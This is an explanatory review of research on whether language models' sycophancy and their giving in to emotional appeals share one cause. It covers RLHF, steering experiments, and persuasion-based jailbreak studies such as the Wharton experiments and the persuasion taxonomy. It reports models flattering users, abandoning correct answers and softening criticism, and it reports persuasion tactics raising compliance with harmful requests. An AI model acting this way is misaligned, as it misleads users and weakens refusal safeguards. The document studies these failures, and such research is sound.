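# Is giving in to emotional appeals the same disposition as sycophancy?

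## The two behaviours and what would make them one disposition

Developers train large language models, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, to be helpful but also to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Two common failures of this training involve the user's opinions and feelings. One is sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear against its better judgment, by agreeing, praising, validating or withholding criticism. The other is giving in to emotional appeals, in which a user pleads with a model, blames it or shows it affection, and this leads it to carry out a request it would normally refuse.

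Sycophancy and giving in to emotional appeals look alike from the outside, since in both the model yields to pressure from a person. If they have the same source, training a model to be less sycophantic should also make its refusals firmer against emotional appeals. Otherwise, developers need a separate remedy and a separate set of tests for each.

A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass's fragility, for example, explains both why it breaks when dropped and why it breaks when hit with a hammer. Sycophancy and yielding to emotional appeals would be one disposition if a single cause inside the model produced both, so that a model with more of that cause did more of each. They could also have partly overlapping causes, or separate ones.

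A harmless example helps to keep the pieces apart. Suppose a school runs a tutoring assistant with instructions to withhold the answers to Friday's quiz, and a student sends it one of four messages:

- **Plain request.** She asks for the answer to question 4.
- **Guilt appeal.** She asks for the same answer and adds that she had counted on the tutor and it is letting her down.
- **False claim.** She writes that summer comes because the Earth is then closer to the Sun, and asks whether that is right. (It isn't. The tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons.)
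- **False claim with distress.** She makes the same claim and mentions that she has cried over this course all week.

The tutor yields to an emotional appeal if it withholds the answer when the student simply requests it but gives it after the guilt appeal. It is sycophantic if it explains the seasons correctly to anyone who simply asks but confirms this student's mistaken version. Her tears in the last message are affective context, meaning information about her emotional state that the model has when it answers, whether or not she is asking for sympathy.

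### Sycophancy and its forms

Agreeing with a user is not sycophantic in itself. If the student had written about the tilt of the axis, the tutor should have agreed with her. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a view of themselves; the reply shifts toward the cue; and the shift reduces the reply's accuracy, scrutiny or appropriate correction. Warmth alone does not meet the last condition. A tutor can kindly say it is sorry about the student's week and then explain the tilt, but it is being sycophantic if it offers comfort in place of the correction. A model may also give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, so *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) analyses only questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.

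Many of the standard sycophancy tests go back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants that are now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. To measure agreement with false beliefs, they had the user tentatively suggest a wrong answer, which cut accuracy by as much as 27%, for Llama 2. To measure giving way to pushback, they expressed doubt about correct answers and asked whether the assistant was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. To measure biased praise, they asked for comments on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions. The comments were more favourable when the user claimed to like the piece or to have written it.

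Emotional validation entered the sycophancy literature later. *ELEPHANT* (2025) introduced a benchmark based on the sociological idea of "face", a person's desired self-image. It defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of that image, whether by affirming the user or by sparing them a correction. On its sets of personal advice questions, models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases on average, far more often than human advisers did. This is weaker evidence of failure than a high rate of false answers would be, because some of those users presumably deserved the sympathy.

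Researchers disagree about how much these forms have in common. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers, of which 44 covered open capitulation on checkable facts and 11 covered open validation of emotions. It also surveyed 106 experts. Nearly all (94.3%) called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but they were divided on which behaviours count. They classed flattery as sycophancy, but mostly not softened feedback or a comforting tone. One benchmark in the review ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model it tested, and another ranked it the least. Any comparison of yielding to appeals with sycophancy therefore has to specify the form of sycophancy, especially since Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate internal patterns for agreement and for praise.

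The word "sycophancy" also implies a motive. The dictionary definitions collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) describe a sycophant as someone who flatters the powerful to win approval or some advantage. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that studies of models measure only outputs, and they suggest a more neutral name, such as "agreeableness bias", where nobody has measured how people perceive the replies. The objection is fair, and it can be met by using "sycophancy" for the pattern in the replies and treating approval-seeking, meaning acting to win the user's good opinion, as one proposed cause.

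### Emotional appeals

An emotional appeal, or pathos in rhetoric, is wording that presses for compliance through pity, guilt, affection, trust or disappointment instead of reasons bearing on the request. *Persuasion Index* (2026), a framework for classifying persuasive text, describes it as influence through emotional resonance that does not require deep logical scrutiny. The student's complaint that the tutor is letting her down is not a reason to release the answers early. If she had written that the class took the quiz on Wednesday, she would have given a reason, though possibly a false one. Real messages often mix emotional appeals with reasons.

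Different kinds of emotional appeal can have different effects, at least among people. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) covers about a thousand conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity. When the asker used guilt, 32.7% of partners donated, compared with 56.0% in the other conversations. Askers may have turned to guilt when a conversation was already going badly, but guilt was still associated with fewer donations after controlling for the partner's mood and interest. So a finding about guilt may not hold for affection, and averaging across "emotional appeals" can hide opposite effects.

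Two rates matter for any harmful request. Direct refusal is refusal of the request made plainly. Refusal under pressure is refusal of the same request when the user adds social or emotional pressure. The appeal effect is the change that the appeal makes:

appeal effect = P(comply | request + appeal) − P(comply | request)

If the tutor gives up the answer in 4 of 100 plain attempts and in 19 of 100 attempts with the guilt appeal, the appeal effect is 15 percentage points. A model that often gives up the answer to plain requests may still have a small appeal effect. Sycophancy can be measured the same way, by how much more often the tutor endorses the closer-to-the-Sun story when the student asserts it than when she asks neutrally what causes summer. If she is also distressed, the tutor may endorse it more often still. Whether the two behaviours are one disposition depends on what causes these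 differences.

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, link the two behaviours by hypothesising that models may comply with some harmful requests because they accommodate the user too much, and not only because the refusal examples used in training have gaps. Their experiments did not separately measure whether a model recognises harm, so they cannot show that it recognises a request as harmful and helps anyway to please the user.

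### How training on ratings can reward pleasing the user

If the two failings share an origin, it is most likely the stage of training that uses human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher. The assistant learns to give raters whatever they actually preferred, including agreement with their own views if they favoured that.

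Sharma and colleagues looked for this in 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They labelled each reply for 23 features and used a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from them. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors that a reply would be chosen, though no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies. The results for the reward model behind Claude 2 were similarly mixed. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It scored the sycophantic reply above a correction with an explanation only in the harder cases, and in a little under half of those. Training more strongly for the reward model's score raised some forms of sycophancy and lowered others, and some sycophancy was present before reinforcement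 learning began. Ratings were therefore only part of the cause in 2023.

A public example came on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Before the launch, standard evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the model. Some expert testers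 felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. This is OpenAI's early diagnosis of its own mistake, and because several changes were made at once, it cannot show how much the user ratings contributed on their own.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such training makes things worse. Write π_base(y | x) for the probability that the starting model gives reply y to prompt x, r(x, y) for the reward, and β for how hard the training pushes. Idealised training produces a new model with

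π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

so that high-reward replies gain probability at the expense of the rest. Suppose the tutor starts out confirming the student's false claim 20% of the time and correcting it 80% of the time, and suppose the reward model scores confirmation one point higher. With β = 1 the tutor confirms the claim 40% of the time, and with β = 2 it does so 65% of the time. If the correction scores higher, the same push drives confirmation down. And a starting model that never confirms the claim has nothing for the training to amplify.

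Whether real reward models favour agreement or correction is therefore an empirical question. The three researchers took a set of questions that each included a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several replies, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the formula implies. They suggest that raters might favour agreement because an agreeable reply can feel more supportive. Raters may also share the user's mistake, a reason that has nothing to do with feelings.

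In a later paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable replies were in three sets of human comparisons, and whether agreement was warranted. In all three, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and this preference was often strongest where the user was right. The team found a clearer effect in automated grading, where a language model scores replies against a written rubric. A rubric for supportiveness, itself written by a model, rewarded replies that "validate their views". The team picked 20 such values that they thought likely to favour sycophancy and trained a small Llama model on two rubrics for each, one stressing the value and one stressing its opposite. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher on average under the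 rubrics that stressed the value, and 5.98 points higher for supportiveness. The effects are modest, and 20 values picked at random gave gaps in both directions, but they show that training a model to be supportive can also make it agree with users when it shouldn't.

None of this establishes that the same ratings teach models to give in to emotional appeals. Sharma and colleagues note that Claude 2 was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. The harmlessness judgments are the ones that bear on refusals. Where developers keep the two signals separate, a bias toward agreement need not carry over to dangerous requests. It might still carry over if training teaches a broader habit of giving people what they seem to want.

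### Looking inside a model

Many explanations can fit the same behaviour, so several experiments on this question look at the model's internal workings. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A direction, or vector, is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept or trait.

The simplest way to find a trait's direction in a model's activations is subtraction. Vennemeyer and colleagues used prompts such as a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5. They recorded the activations for replies that echoed the false claim and for replies that did not, averaged each group, and subtracted the second average from the first. Real models have thousands of numbers in their activations, but if a model had only two, and they averaged (3, 1) for sycophantic replies and (1, 1) for the others, the direction would be (2, 0), meaning that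 only the first number is related to the trait.

A direction found in this way may correlate with the behaviour without causing it. Researchers can test whether it has any influence by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtracting it, and observing what the model writes. If adding it makes the tutor confirm more false claims, the direction has some influence on sycophancy. The effect ends when the researcher stops steering, because the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes, haven't changed. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. This changes the weights, so its effects remain.

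Both methods need controls. Any large enough change to the activations can alter behaviour, including by making the replies incoherent, so careful researchers repeat the procedure with random directions and check the quality of the output. In the largest model that Wang and colleagues trained, random directions applied at high strength reduced sycophancy as much as the direction chosen to reduce it.

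### Four tests of sameness

If one disposition lies behind both failings, four things should hold.

1. **Shared triggers.** What raises one raises the other. The guilt that gets the quiz answer out of the tutor should also make it more likely to confirm the false claim.
2. **Shared proneness.** Models that are more sycophantic than others should also have larger appeal effects.
3. **A shared internal cause.** One change inside the model, such as steering along a single direction, should move both.
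4. **Transfer of fixes.** Training or instructions that reduce one should reduce the other.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran much the same tests on a related pair of behaviours. They compared deference to a user's factual claims with in-context updating, the generally useful process by which a model revises its answer in light of new information in the conversation. The triggers overlapped, since a false claim moved models whether it came from the user, a textbook or an expert. The model more prone to one behaviour was also more prone to the other. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a reliable source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Instructions against deferring to the user also lowered deference to good sources. In two smaller open models, the researchers set 1,000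 weights out of billions to zero, chosen only for their part in sycophancy. The models then resisted users more and learned less from reliable sources, but kept their general abilities.

Even this does not make the two behaviours identical. When the researchers selected weights again, using examples with reliable sources and no user opinion, about a third of the 1,000 matched the earlier set, whereas repeating the original selection on new samples gave 70 to 85% overlap. The two behaviours therefore share some weights, but each also has some of its own. The researchers also found no consistent evidence that the mechanism extends to overly positive feedback on a user's work or to excessive validation of a user's subjective judgments and moral views.

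Each test can mislead on its own. The same trigger may cause the two behaviours for different reasons. The student's guilt appeal might make the tutor give away the answers because it suggests an emergency, and give way on the facts because it makes correction seem unkind. Triggers are also hard to isolate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote test messages to represent seven kinds of pressure, including emotional pressure, but two automated judges agreed that the intended kind was dominant in only 23.3% of the messages they checked.

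As with any correlation, a third factor may explain the correlations across models. A model less sure of its answers will give way more easily to everybody, and an old model with weak safety training may do badly on both measures for unrelated reasons. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad raise the point about confidence, which is why they also varied the instructions within a single model.

An internal change that affects both behaviours doesn't show that they are one disposition, because it may affect many other behaviours too. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that steering against sycophancy, under a neutral prompt, also cut a model's agreement with plain facts from 100% to 70%. That doesn't make believing facts and flattering users the same disposition. Fixes can also be too broad. A tutor that has learned to refuse every request would pass tests for both behaviours without being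 useful to students.

A failed test doesn't settle the question either. If the tutor never gives up the answers under any appeal, its appeal effect is zero however sycophantic it is, because strong refusal training may mask a tendency to give in. A persuasive case for a single disposition combines three findings: the same appeals shift both behaviours, a specific internal change shifts both without affecting agreement with true claims or responses to harmless requests, and a fix for one behaviour carries over to requests it never covered.

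### Why a model might yield to an appeal

Suppose the tutor does give the student her answer after the guilt appeal. Four explanations compete, and they differ on what else should happen.

| Explanation | What should raise compliance | What should weaken the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-seeking | Disappointment, affection or praise: signs that the student's good opinion is at stake | The student will never see the reply |
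| Concern for the user | Signs that she is suffering and that the answers would relieve it | Evidence that the answers would leave her worse off |
| Changed reading of the facts | Details that make the release look harmless, permitted or urgent | The same feeling without the details |
| General readiness to comply | Almost any push, including a flat order or mere repetition | Little that concerns emotion, so long as the pushing goes on |

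Approval-seeking is the most obvious single explanation for both failings, since confirming the false claim and handing over the answers both please the student. The best direct test so far goes against it, at least for factual questions. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told four frontier models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief skewed the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. But the test involved no pleading, and it bears more on whether models calculate what will please the user than on whether they agree out of habit. A model that ratings have trained to be agreeable might stay agreeable even when the user won't see the answer. There may also be more than one social motive. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) hypothesises three modes of sycophancy, each with its own triggers: warmth,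 approval-seeking and conflict avoidance. Guilt could plausibly work through any of them.

Concern for the user means only that the reply depends on signs of the user's welfare, whether or not the model feels anything. Rehani and colleagues found that people who read conversations with chatbots tended to rate the more sycophantic ones as more empathetic too. But the two should lead to different replies. A tutor that responded to the student's real interests would be gentle with her in the fourth message and still correct her, because she will lose marks for the error. It would confirm her claim only if its concern were limited to how she feels in the next minute.

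On the third explanation, the emotion itself matters little. The student's story contains, or seems to contain, information that leads the tutor to treat the request as one it may grant. A guilt appeal with no factual content should then achieve little, and the same facts in a flat tone should work as well as the tearful version. Another test is to ask the model to rate how harmful the request is, with and without the story. If factual sycophancy comes from giving a user's assertions too much weight as evidence, as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue, then yielding to a sad story could come from the same fault, and the two failings would be one disposition that involves no approval-seeking.

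A general readiness to comply would also unite the two behaviours, but it would affect other behaviour too. A tutor with this disposition would refuse weakly even when asked directly, without pressure. It would also go along with true claims and ordinary instructions for the same reason that it goes along with false claims and forbidden requests. A developer who reduced this readiness would get a tutor that refused more firmly and confirmed fewer false claims, but was also slower to help with homework.

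## The Wharton persuasion experiments: do appeals to liking work better than other pressure?

If models give in to appeals because they seek the user's approval, praise and claims of closeness should move them more than pressure unrelated to the relationship, such as a deadline. Two large experiments from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School allow that comparison. Their authors include Robert Cialdini, a psychologist known for sorting methods of persuasion into seven principles.

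Three of the principles depend on the relationship between two people. People tend to help those they like (liking), and praise encourages liking. They also prefer to help those who share an identity with them, such as family (unity), and they return favours (reciprocity). The other four don't need a relationship. People defer to experts (authority), try to stay consistent with what they have said or done (commitment), want what is about to run out (scarcity) and do what others do (social proof).

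### Matched prompts and scoring

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) began by testing GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on two requests it often refused: to insult the user and to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control with similar length, tone and context that left the principle out. The persuasive prompt for liking praised the model before making the request, while its control praised humankind. In the tutoring example, one student would compliment the tutor before asking for the quiz answer, and another would compliment the school library. The team ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of request, principle and prompt type, for a total of 28,000.

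*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that compliance rose from 33.4% with control prompts to 72.1% with persuasive ones. For this second paper, the team ran a stricter experiment on three of the smaller, cheaper models from major developers: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three reasoned step by step before answering. Each request was for help making one of six regulated substances, each from a different category, such as opioids or stimulants. The team ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance and prompt, 126,000 in total. In this experiment, compliance rose from 35.3% with control prompts to 51.3% with persuasive ones.

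The smaller increase could be due to the reasoning, the newer safety training or the different request, since all three changed at once. The team had also used a pilot to exclude substances that models always refused or always helped with. This makes an effect easier to detect, but it limits the results to borderline requests.

In the first study, a language model scored each reply as compliance or refusal, and the team checked a sample by hand. Newer models often give partial answers, so the second study added a middle score for replies that named the chemicals but left out details such as quantities and temperatures. A language model again did the scoring, and two people rated a sample of replies as a check. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), a news report with interviews, gives the sample size as 70 conversations. The human ratings correlated with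 the model's at about 0.73, which is good agreement but well short of perfect. Random scoring errors would affect both kinds of prompt, so they can't explain why the persuasive prompts got more compliance. However, the overall rates count partial answers as compliance, so they overstate how often a user would have got a complete recipe.

### Results by principle

The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the models complied, first with the matched control and then with the persuasive prompt.

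| Principle | What the persuasive prompt added | Insult (GPT-4o mini) | Lidocaine (GPT-4o mini) | Six substances (three newer models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | Praise for the model | 28.3 → 49.6 | 99.9 → 99.6 | 19 → 26 |
| Unity | A family-like bond | 2.1 → 46.5 | 29.6 → 54.2 | 23 → 45 |
| Reciprocity | More effort by the user on the model's behalf | 12.2 → 22.5 | 85.4 → 92.3 | 24 → 31 |
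| Authority | A famous expert | 31.9 → 72.4 | 4.7 → 95.2 | 25 → 35 |
| Commitment | A milder request that the model had just granted | 18.8 → 100 | 0.7 → 100 | 47 → 83 |
| Scarcity | A short time limit | 13.2 → 85.1 | 47.9 → 77.0 | 54 → 63 |
| Social proof | A claim that others do the same | 90.4 → 95.8 | 1.0 → 17.5 | 57 → 76 |

The relationship principles (liking, unity and reciprocity) worked no better than the other four. In the first study, they raised compliance by 18 percentage points on average, while the others raised it by 54. Liking had no room to raise compliance with the lidocaine request, but for insults alone the averages were still 25 and 50 points. In the second study, which used newer models, the averages were 12 and 18.5 points. Commitment accounts for nearly all of that gap, since the other three principles averaged just under 13 points without it. On the newer models,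 then, appeals to the relationship worked about as well as most other pressure.

Liking is the principle closest to approval-seeking, but in the second study it raised compliance by only 7 points, the same as reciprocity, while unity raised it by 22. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* gives an extreme case. In an imagined scene, Claude Haiku 4.5 helped with a request about a steroid 6% of the time when a stranger asked and 66% of the time when a close relative did. Approval-seeking could explain the difference, but so could an assumption that a relative is less likely to misuse the answer.

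Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that commitment raised the share of requests GPT-5 mini did not refuse from 32.7% to 65.8%.

The order of the principles is less dependable. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating it as a general ranking, because the effects varied substantially with how they worded each principle. When they tried three other insults and two other drugs on GPT-4o mini, commitment remained the most reliable principle, but the order of the others changed. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, 22 of 49 combinations of request and principle were uninformative, because the model either always complied with the control prompt or never complied with either prompt. In the other 27, persuasion raised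 compliance from 23% to 33%.

### Persuasion compared with simply asking

A matched control isolates one ingredient of an appeal, but only the control for commitment was the bare question. The others had their own lead-ins, which mattered a great deal. GPT-4o mini answered the bare lidocaine question 0.7% of the time, but 99.9% of the time after the liking control, which had a polite lead-in with no praise for the model. That lead-in had about as large an effect as the strongest of the seven principles.

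On the newer models, many of the lead-ins lowered compliance. These models complied with the bare question 47% of the time, but only 26% of the time when the user praised them, 31% with reciprocity and 45% with unity. Praise got more compliance than its matched control but less than the bare question. The comparison with the bare question is rough, because the prompts differ in several ways and some set up an imagined scene. But it uses the same models and substances throughout, and it counts against approval-seeking as the main cause. If approval-seeking were the main cause, praise should have got more compliance than the bare question.

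Jordan found a similar problem with baselines in an experiment on nine models. Every model became less likely to grant a request after first answering a harmless question on the same topic, with an average drop of about 18 points. An appeal that only reversed this drop would look effective compared with a control that used the same opening question, even though the user would have done just as well by making the request directly.

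The newer models also sometimes recognised the tactics. In the liking condition, one model's reasoning included "The user is trying to butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when a model detects a tactic, so they had to make their cues subtler. Because the second study used these subtler cues, newer models might resist an obvious appeal, such as a tearful plea, more than its results suggest.

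### Guilt, pity and the earlier taxonomy

An appeal to liking is also a mild test of emotional pressure, because a user who praises the model has already given their approval and, unlike one who expresses disappointment, isn't threatening to withdraw it. Neither Wharton study tested disappointment, guilt or pity.

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested a wider range of persuasion techniques in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They drew on social science to sort 40 techniques into 13 strategies. One strategy consists of positive emotional appeals, negative emotional appeals and storytelling, and another includes compliments and appeals to loyalty. They started with 42 harmful requests, all of which GPT-3.5 had blocked when they were worded plainly. They trained a language model to rewrite each request in 20 versions per technique, then sent the resulting 33,600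 prompts to GPT-3.5. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the reply the highest of five scores for harmfulness.

Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% for some kinds of request. *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2025), which builds on the taxonomy, lists those two, misrepresentation and evidence-based persuasion as the four most effective techniques, none of which is emotional. But the order depended on the request. Negative emotional appeals worked better for political campaigning than for unlicensed legal advice, while the reverse was true of logical appeals.

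These results suggest that apparent reasons had more effect on GPT-3.5 than appeals to feelings did, but they don't isolate the effect of the appeals, because rewriting a request can also change what it asks for. In one of the team's published examples of a negative emotional appeal, the user also asks only for a general description. Such a change can matter more than any appeal. Jordan reworded 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. Models had sometimes refused the original requests, but they answered 263 of the reworded ones on every attempt. None of these requests came from the most harmful group, so the figure may not apply to that group.

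In their second experiment, Zeng and colleagues tried all 40 persuasion techniques on each of 50 harmful requests, going through the list up to three times. They got harmful answers to 88% of the requests from GPT-4 and 68% from Llama 2, but none from Claude 2. Yet Claude 2 was one of the five assistants in which Sharma and colleagues had found sycophancy, so a model can evidently be sycophantic without being easy to talk into harmful help. This would be expected if the two failings were separate, but firm refusal training could also have hidden a tendency they share.

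### Do models copy human responses?

Meincke and colleagues attribute their results to patterns learned in training, not to approval-seeking. Human writing contains many exchanges in which one person cites an expert, does a favour or offers a compliment, and the other then agrees. A model that learns to predict such text learns that agreement tends to follow these cues. Human ratings then reinforce this tendency, because raters reward replies that seem polite and cooperative. The team call the resulting behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it resembles human behaviour without requiring human feelings. Zeng and colleagues had also suggested that persuasive language in the training text might be a cause.

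The part about ratings matters most for the comparison with sycophancy, since the same ratings could cause both failings. But the Wharton team didn't vary the training, so their experiments can't separate the effect of ratings from the effect of human text.

Meincke and Shapiro described to Dolan an observation that supports the idea that models copy people. A model was more likely to do something when told that people in a survey said it should, but citing a survey of AIs had no effect. Human writing often describes people following other people, but presumably rarely describes them deferring to the opinions of AIs.

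If models copy human responses, however, their reactions should resemble people's in size and direction. Meincke and colleagues note that the effects in their first study were instead about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments.

Jordan tested the direction of the effect with door-in-the-face, a technique that the Wharton team had left out. It relies on people being more likely to grant a smaller request after they have just refused a large one. Jordan asked nine models for critical opinions about kinds of institution, either directly or after they had refused a more extreme version of the same request. Claude Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger request. Three other Anthropic models also complied more. But compliance fell by 15.5 to 23 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini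 3.1 Pro, and barely changed for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All of these models learned from human writing, so their training on it can't alone explain why they reacted in opposite ways. Differences in developers' later training probably matter too.

Jordan tentatively suggests that a model tends to continue the policy of its previous reply. This would also explain why commitment was so strong in the Wharton studies, where the model had just granted a milder request of the same kind. Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, tested the same seven principles on six open models, but they put each appeal into a single message, with no earlier answer from the model. Commitment then came fifth or sixth of the seven on every model. Its strength in the Wharton studies therefore seems to come mostly from the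 earlier answer, which has little to do with how the user feels. In the single-message tests, scarcity and social proof were the strongest principles overall, and liking ranked between third and sixth.

The other explanations fit parts of the evidence. An expert's involvement or a claim that many students ask the same question could make a request look legitimate, so authority and social proof may get much of their effect by changing how the models interpret the facts. Neither Wharton study checked this by having the models rate how harmful the requests were. A general readiness to comply fits the increases in all 21 cases, but not newer models' resistance once they detect a tactic. Approval-seeking may still play a part, because deferring to important people is typical of a sycophant, and in the second study's authority prompt the famous scientist made the request herself.

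GPT-4o mini may also have shown concern for the user in the first study. In the control prompt for unity, the user confided that few people understood them, then asked for an insult and assured the model that this was fine. The model complied 2.1% of the time, compared with 18.8% when the user simply asked for the insult. The sign of loneliness seems to have made it more protective, whereas a model that wanted to please this user would have complied. However, this is one prompt on one older model.

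## Emotional context without a plea: effects on honest judgment and on refusal

A user's loneliness or distress can also appear as background, without a request for special treatment. Several experiments from 2026 tested how such background affects larger sets of models. If the same tendency to give way causes both failings, a user's mood that makes a model more lenient about their mistakes should also make it more willing to help them with something harmful.

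### Judging a stranger and judging the user

Questions about personal conduct rarely have a correct answer to check a model's reply against, so *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares each model with itself. The paper draws on research into ingratiation, in which researchers look for a gap between what people think and what they tell someone whose approval they want.

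The team took 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each of seven models first read a post as the story of an unnamed narrator and commented on the narrator's actions. The team asked in five wordings and took the majority verdict as the model's independent judgment. The model then received the identical text as a message from the user, with no added instruction, and replied once. GPT-4.1 labelled whether every reply implied that the writer had acted wrongly. On a sample, its labels agreed well with those of three human annotators.

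In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as someone they disliked in college, doesn't disclose it and pushes the jury towards a conviction. When the story was about a stranger, the model called the conduct highly unethical and possibly illegal. When the juror was the user, it said that disclosing the connection might have been a good idea. When it also had a note that the user had been feeling sad lately, it mostly reassured them that feeling satisfied was understandable.

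All seven models went easier on the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped the smallest share of the critical verdicts it had given on the narrator (27.7%), and Llama 3.3 70B dropped the largest (46.3%). Llama switched from clearing the narrator to blaming the user in 4.0% of cases. Claude never did, but it had cleared only about 12 narrators.

These shares probably overstate how much depends on who is listening, because the model is asked for an evaluation in the first stage but has to infer what the user wants from the post alone in the second. The label also has only two values, so a reply that takes no position counts as clearing the user. The figures therefore measure how often criticism disappears, whether or not approval replaces it.

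### Adding the user's mood

The team then kept the second stage as it was and added a note about the user's recent mood to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. A chatbot with a memory feature might store such a note. This comparison is cleaner because only the note changes. Across the seven models, the share of missing criticism rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points when the note described loneliness, 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. The effect was largest in Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 17.1 to 25.0 points depending on the mood, and smallest in Claude and Llama.

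Joy had about 60% of the effect of loneliness, which complicates the idea that models are protecting vulnerable users, since a cheerful user needs no protection. Perhaps any personal detail softens a model's judgment. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no version with an unemotional detail, such as the user's job. The gap of about five points between loneliness and joy is therefore a safer estimate of the effect of loneliness itself.

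Even that part could be reasonable. People may judge a harsh remark more leniently when they know the speaker was lonely. The team never told the models that the narrator in the stranger's version was lonely too, so the mood may have affected the models' judgments by changing how they read the facts.

Most models gave similar results whether they learned of the user's mood from a background note or from an earlier message. But Claude's share of missing criticism rose by 16.0 points when users mentioned their distress in an earlier message, far more than with the background note. Earlier work that Li and colleagues build on found that a user's sadness also made models agree more often with false beliefs on factual questions, especially models trained to be warm.

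### Retreat into non-committal answers

A model can withhold criticism without agreeing. To separate the two, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 posts from r/TrueUnpopularOpinion, where people post views they expect others to reject. This time the labels were agreement, partial agreement, disagreement and no stance. Even without a note about mood, the models moved towards the user's view when addressing the user. Llama turned 46.8% of its disagreements into partial agreement, and 39.5% of its partial agreements into full agreement. Jumps from disagreement to full agreement were rare or absent in every model.

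Negative moods generally made models less likely to endorse the user's opinion and much more likely to take no stance at all. When GPT-4o had a note that the user was angry, the share of its disagreements that changed to no stance rose by 63.2 points. That figure is imprecise because GPT-4o had disagreed with only about 38 posts, but Gemini also showed increases of 22.0 to 44.9 points under nearly every mood. Claude hardly changed. Positive moods tended to increase both full agreement and evasion.

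Li and colleagues call this retreat evasive sycophancy. In replies that took no stance, they found that models often responded only to the least controversial part of a post. For example, a model answered a complaint about political hypocrisy by remarking that online discussions can become heated. Gemini tended to restate the opinion, DeepSeek-V3 to comfort the user, and GPT-5 to ask open-ended questions.

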